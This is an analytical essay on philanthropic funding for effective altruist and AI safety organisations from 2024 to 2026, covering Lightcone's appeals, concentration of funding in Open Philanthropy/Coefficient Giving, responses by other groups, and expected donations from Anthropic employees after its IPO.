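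Lightcone does not appear to have opened a third year-end appeal by early December 2026. That month, Mowshowitz (2026) focused on Lightcone Commons in *Giving Tuesday*, his annual advice to donors.

### Who gave the money

Lightcone's appeals reached a wide audience, including readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, which shared the second appeal in *Open Thread 413*. Many people gave modest sums. One reader described nine stages of deliberation before giving $1,000, and another gave $10. Lightcone offered plaques on Lighthaven's benches for gifts of $1,000, but so many donors wanted one that it ran short of benches and raised the price to $2,000.

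Twelve donors who named their amounts in comments on the first appeal gave a total of about $36,000, less than 2 per cent of the $2.1 million total. Half of them gave at least $3,000. The user drethelin opened the campaign with $150,000, about four times as much as all twelve combined. Raising $2.1 million from gifts of $1,000 would take 2,100 people, about a fifth of LessWrong's active users with accounts.

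The twelve are not a random sample, and Lightcone has not published a full breakdown by size. Its running total included donations from any source, so some of the $2.1 million may have come from institutions. Still, the known gifts suggest that wealthy individuals provided much of the money, as Buterin and McCaleb had in 2023. Small donors probably did not provide most of the money, though they may have been most of the people who gave.

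*My 2025 donations so far* lists $100,000 for Lightcone, given largely out of respect for Habryka's thinking and judgement. The donor did not want to encourage anyone with less than a few million dollars in assets to donate at all, because they thought people with influence over the community should not have to make decisions from a sense of scarcity.

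## The risks of one dominant funder, and how others responded

When Berger announced Good Ventures' withdrawal in June 2024, he called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks. The most obvious danger is that the funder changes course. Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on the welfare of wild animals, got about half its budget from Open Philanthropy and had to plan for losing all of it. Its last grant ran until mid-2026, which gave it about two years to adjust.

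A dominant funder can also affect what people attempt while it is still giving money. Grantees who depend on it have a reason to avoid anything it may dislike, and they often have to guess what that is. In a later forum argument, Habryka said Open Philanthropy had become very hesitant to fund anything that looked right-wing in American politics. One reply called this false, and another pointed to older grants, including one in 2021 to an arm of the American Conservative Union. Whoever was right, a cautious applicant might well have dropped a conservative project after reading that exchange. This kind of harm is hard to measure because the projects never start.

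Dominance is also a problem for the funder, because people hold it responsible for the whole field. Moskovitz complained that critics blamed him even for things his foundation did not do. When one foundation pays for most of a field, its refusal to fund a project can close it, so people treat the refusal as something the foundation did. He also found that having a second large funder in the field did not protect him. He wrote that after FTX collapsed, outsiders saw him as one more follower of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

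Each of these problems can make the others worse. A donor tired of taking the blame becomes more cautious or leaves, and grantees who expect this become more careful. Berger thought more donors would make the funding steadier and save Good Ventures some of the time and energy that came with providing so large a share of it. Moskovitz also wanted more donors. He had felt that "plurality was happening" when FTX appeared, and he became fixated on the subject once FTX was gone. Habryka agreed that the field needed more funders, but he disagreed with Moskovitz about how to get them and thought Open Philanthropy had already obstructed the attempt.

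### Lightspeed Grants

Habryka held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how centralised funding had become. He had worked for years on SFF's system and then on Lightspeed Grants, partly to bring in other funders. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund this work and had repeatedly discouraged him from doing it.

Another forum user found the complaint odd, because Tallinn already wanted to give away large sums and could stay independent by paying for the tools himself. If Open Philanthropy paid for them, the user argued, the arrangement would look more like regranting, in which a funder lets other people choose where its money goes but can stop at any time.

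Habryka replied that he had asked only for development and running costs, not for money to give away. This is a good answer, because donors who used the finished software would have had no obligation to Open Philanthropy, while any money it supplied for grants would still have been its own. He said the discouragement had done more damage than the refusal, and that most of the discouragement had reached him through casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them.

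Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded Habryka, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time, but he was relying on Habryka's account. It is also unclear whether Lightspeed would have found many new donors in 2023, just after the collapse of FTX. Lightcone Commons arrived in 2026, when far more people expected to have money to give away.

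Besides Open Philanthropy, another obstacle was that when money seemed plentiful, prominent effective altruists had discouraged "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. One forum user who had also discouraged it now largely regretted doing so.

### More donors for Open Philanthropy

Moskovitz hoped new donors would join Open Philanthropy and make it less dependent on him. He argued that his apparent power over it came from the lack of other money rather than formal control. He was willing to leave its board, or to enlarge the board so that his vote counted for less.

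Habryka doubted that this would work while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures shared a public identity. He expected that critics would not check who had paid for a particular grant, so another donor's choices would still affect Moskovitz's reputation. Knowing this, the staff would consider Moskovitz's preferences even when spending someone else's money. Habryka thought that if a donor with more than about $200 million came along, some of the staff should leave to set up a separate organisation. Moskovitz answered that FTX's foundation had been separate and he had suffered from its disgrace anyway. That is a fair reason to doubt that separation would protect Moskovitz, but it doesn't show that a new donor could get independent advice from his staff.

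Another participant thought Habryka was too pessimistic about the long run, since many think tanks have started with one backer and gone on to advise many. Berger said that Open Philanthropy was already open to working with other funders in the areas Good Ventures had dropped, but an anonymous user had heard that the staff had instructions to stop this work rather than look for other funding.

Open Philanthropy then put more effort into finding donors. In June 2024 Berger was recruiting someone to lead a partnerships team, and by November 2025 it had a director of partnerships, Liz Givens. She and Berger had written about why AI safety needed more philanthropic money (Open Philanthropy, 2025). In the same newsletter, Open Philanthropy reported that a donation match, which one of its programme directors announced with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had raised $2.4 million for farm animal groups.

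It became Coefficient Giving that same month, partly to distinguish itself from Good Ventures, and divided its work into funds that outside donors could join. It sought people who could give more than $250,000 a year. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient had raised more than $300 million from other donors "in the last few years". (Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI, and supplied this figure itself.)

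That is just over half of what Good Ventures paid out on Coefficient's recommendation in 2023. The $300 million also went to global health and wellbeing, while Berger's warning about relying on one funder had applied most strongly to catastrophic risks. Coefficient conceded in October 2025 that it still held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. The new name addressed part of Habryka's objection, but the partnerships had so far mainly helped the causes with the least need for them.

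### The endowment proposal

One forum user suggested that Good Ventures could avoid the problem by giving a large lump sum to a legally independent grantmaker. The grantmaker might spend the money quickly and then close, or pay out a little each year. Either way, Good Ventures could tell critics that it no longer chose the grants.

Moskovitz's team had called this idea naive when he proposed it, and he had come to agree. He cited the Chesa Boudin affair as evidence that critics would still hold him responsible.

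A supporter of the idea conceded that Good Ventures would still be blamed for the grantmaker's decisions, and disliked using intermediaries to hide an association. But the grantmaker would make those decisions independently. This would be better for grantees, because Good Ventures could not take the money back and they would have less reason to worry about Moskovitz's opinion of them. The arrangement could be worse for Moskovitz than ordinary giving, since he would be held responsible for grants he could no longer stop. He said he might return to the idea in some years if "real plurality" proved impossible.

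### What it costs to have more funders

Finding donors takes staff time, and charities often have no money set aside for it. If a project costs $200,000 and a funder grants exactly $200,000, nothing is left to pay for finding the next funder. One forum user compared this with fast-growing companies, where sales and marketing can make up 20 to 60 per cent of costs. The user suggested that Open Philanthropy could put 20 to 40 per cent of its money towards growth, either by looking for donors itself or by giving grantees extra money for fundraising.

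Twenty per cent seems too high. That share of what Good Ventures paid out through Open Philanthropy in 2023 would be $115 million, so the effort would have to attract that much new money just to break even. A smaller allowance would be easier to justify. Lightcone's second appeal was almost 15,000 words long, and its team also had a website and a conference venue to run.

Fundraising takes more work as the number of donors grows. If 50 charities each approach 100 people, they make 5,000 approaches, whereas a single foundation would have received 50 applications. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns of this problem in raising money from wealthy AI company staff, and of the temptation to be less than honest to raise more.

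More funders also means more chances for a bad project to find support. If each funder has a 10 per cent chance of backing a particular project that would harm the wider field, and five funders decide independently, the chance that at least one will back it is 41 per cent. A forum user who favoured having more funders raised this problem, saying that FTX's rapid spending had paid for things that made effective altruism and Open Philanthropy look bad. The same user pointed out that news articles still described Lighthaven as an effective altruist venue, even if Open Philanthropy did not fund it.

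The same arithmetic applies to a good project that most funders misjudge. More funders help if the projects a cautious foundation turns down are mostly good but unusual, and do harm if they are mostly damaging. Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about which description fit the rationality community.

### How other organisations responded

Rethink Priorities wrote that much of its work over the previous 18 months, including studies of shrimp and farmed insects, had received funding from areas Good Ventures was leaving. The Navigation Fund, another grantmaking foundation, committed to sustaining the insect work through 2026. Other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still lacked secure funding, and Rethink Priorities sought $920,000 for its animal welfare work in 2025. The loss of funding for research on digital minds was less certain. The group had found some replacement money but no long-term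 commitments.

Rethink Priorities also works on global health and public surveys, so the withdrawal did not threaten it the way it threatened Lightcone. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, November 2025) sets a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 and says the group could make good use of at least $9.3 million. It still lists animal welfare and digital minds among the group's subjects.

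The loss was more serious for Wild Animal Initiative and also affected other researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Wild Animal Initiative academic field building* records a grant of $2.5 million for the group to pass on to academics. For 2025, Wild Animal Initiative planned to cut these onward grants from $2 million to $670,000 because it did not know whether it could sustain them after Open Philanthropy left. It set a total budget of about $3.78 million and aimed to raise $2.68 million during 2024, while looking for donors outside effective altruism.

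The Navigation Fund also planned to fill Open Philanthropy's place in wild animal welfare, at least through the end of 2026. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* estimated that this would keep a programme at New York University going for about another year and a half. The Navigation Fund didn't publish a list of the groups it was supporting, apparently because at least one of them thought being listed would hurt its reputation. This made it harder for smaller donors to see which groups still needed money.

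This rescue helped until a set date, but it replaced one large funder with another. In late 2025, Wild Animal Initiative (2025) told readers that individual donors had an "unusually pivotal role" because other large funders were changing their priorities too.

The rationalist group behind the prediction market Manifold, the funding site Manifund and the Manifest conference had never received money from Open Philanthropy, so it had none to lose in 2024. A member of the group guessed that Open Philanthropy had at first found the group's work hard to understand, and had later seen it as a reputational risk because of some of Manifest's speakers.

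Many effective altruists at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, held valuable shares they could not yet sell. In *Proposal Anthropic equity swap*, Manifund suggested reaching new donors by matching these employees with outside donors who had cash and wanted a stake in the company. An employee could then give $100,000 to a charity such as MATS immediately, and the outside donor would hold the financial interest in the shares until a later sale. By April 2025, Anthropic was not very interested and was pursuing another arrangement.

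Lightcone tried to make fundraising cheaper for others. It receives donations and keeps accounts for several small projects under its own charitable status, free of charge. Other organisations usually take 6 to 12 per cent for this service. The projects received about $1 million in 2025, so they kept an extra $60,000 to $120,000.

### Money from Anthropic's staff

In December 2025 Habryka estimated a 35 per cent chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026. If it did so at a valuation of about $300 billion, he would not be surprised to see its employees trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026 and more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2027.

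Anthropic went public in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion, five times the valuation he had assumed. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock. The company matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one and those from newer employees one to one. At $95 a share, the match would add another $53 billion.

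Habryka may have been right about the size of the gifts, but he seems to have expected them too soon. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Some raised cash in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. To reach $20 billion in 2027, donors would have to pass on about a quarter of the $76 billion in pledges and matches that year. They may not hurry, because many will put shares into donor-advised funds, which let people take a tax deduction now and choose charities later, with no annual minimum for payouts.

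Two larger sums are even less certain. Anthropic put shares worth about $74 billion into a fund it wholly owns, but has given no timetable for distributing them. Its seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in the giving programme. That makes more than 2,500 potential donors in a field where two people have long provided most of the money. Some may support the causes that Good Ventures left. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo expected neglected causes to benefit because many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism. Cameron Meyer Shorb, Wild Animal Initiative's director, told Pollard that he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy,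 and that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

But these donors' wealth depends on a single share price. The estimated value of the staff pledges, the company's matches and its fund fell from $156 billion to $144 billion within four days of the start of trading. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. A crash could therefore leave both the new donors and the old one with less to give. It would still do less damage than the collapse of FTX, since charities would probably not have to return gifts of honestly earned stock, as Transformer noted.

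The donors may also think alike. Employees with little free time could leave the choice of charities to Coefficient, so many people's donations would depend on the same judgement. Berger said in July 2026 that Coefficient might grow a lot, but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

Another difficulty is that some of the most likely recipients monitor Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from AI companies. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She has not proved this, but other groups could reach the same conclusion and soften their criticism of Anthropic to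 please its staff.

One reader of Lightcone's second appeal asked whether a few rich Anthropic employees might soon cover most of its needs. They easily could, since Lightcone needed about $2 million for the year. But Habryka described Lightcone's attitude to the AI companies as "relatively adversarial", so it might again depend on donors who had reasons to be uncomfortable with its work.
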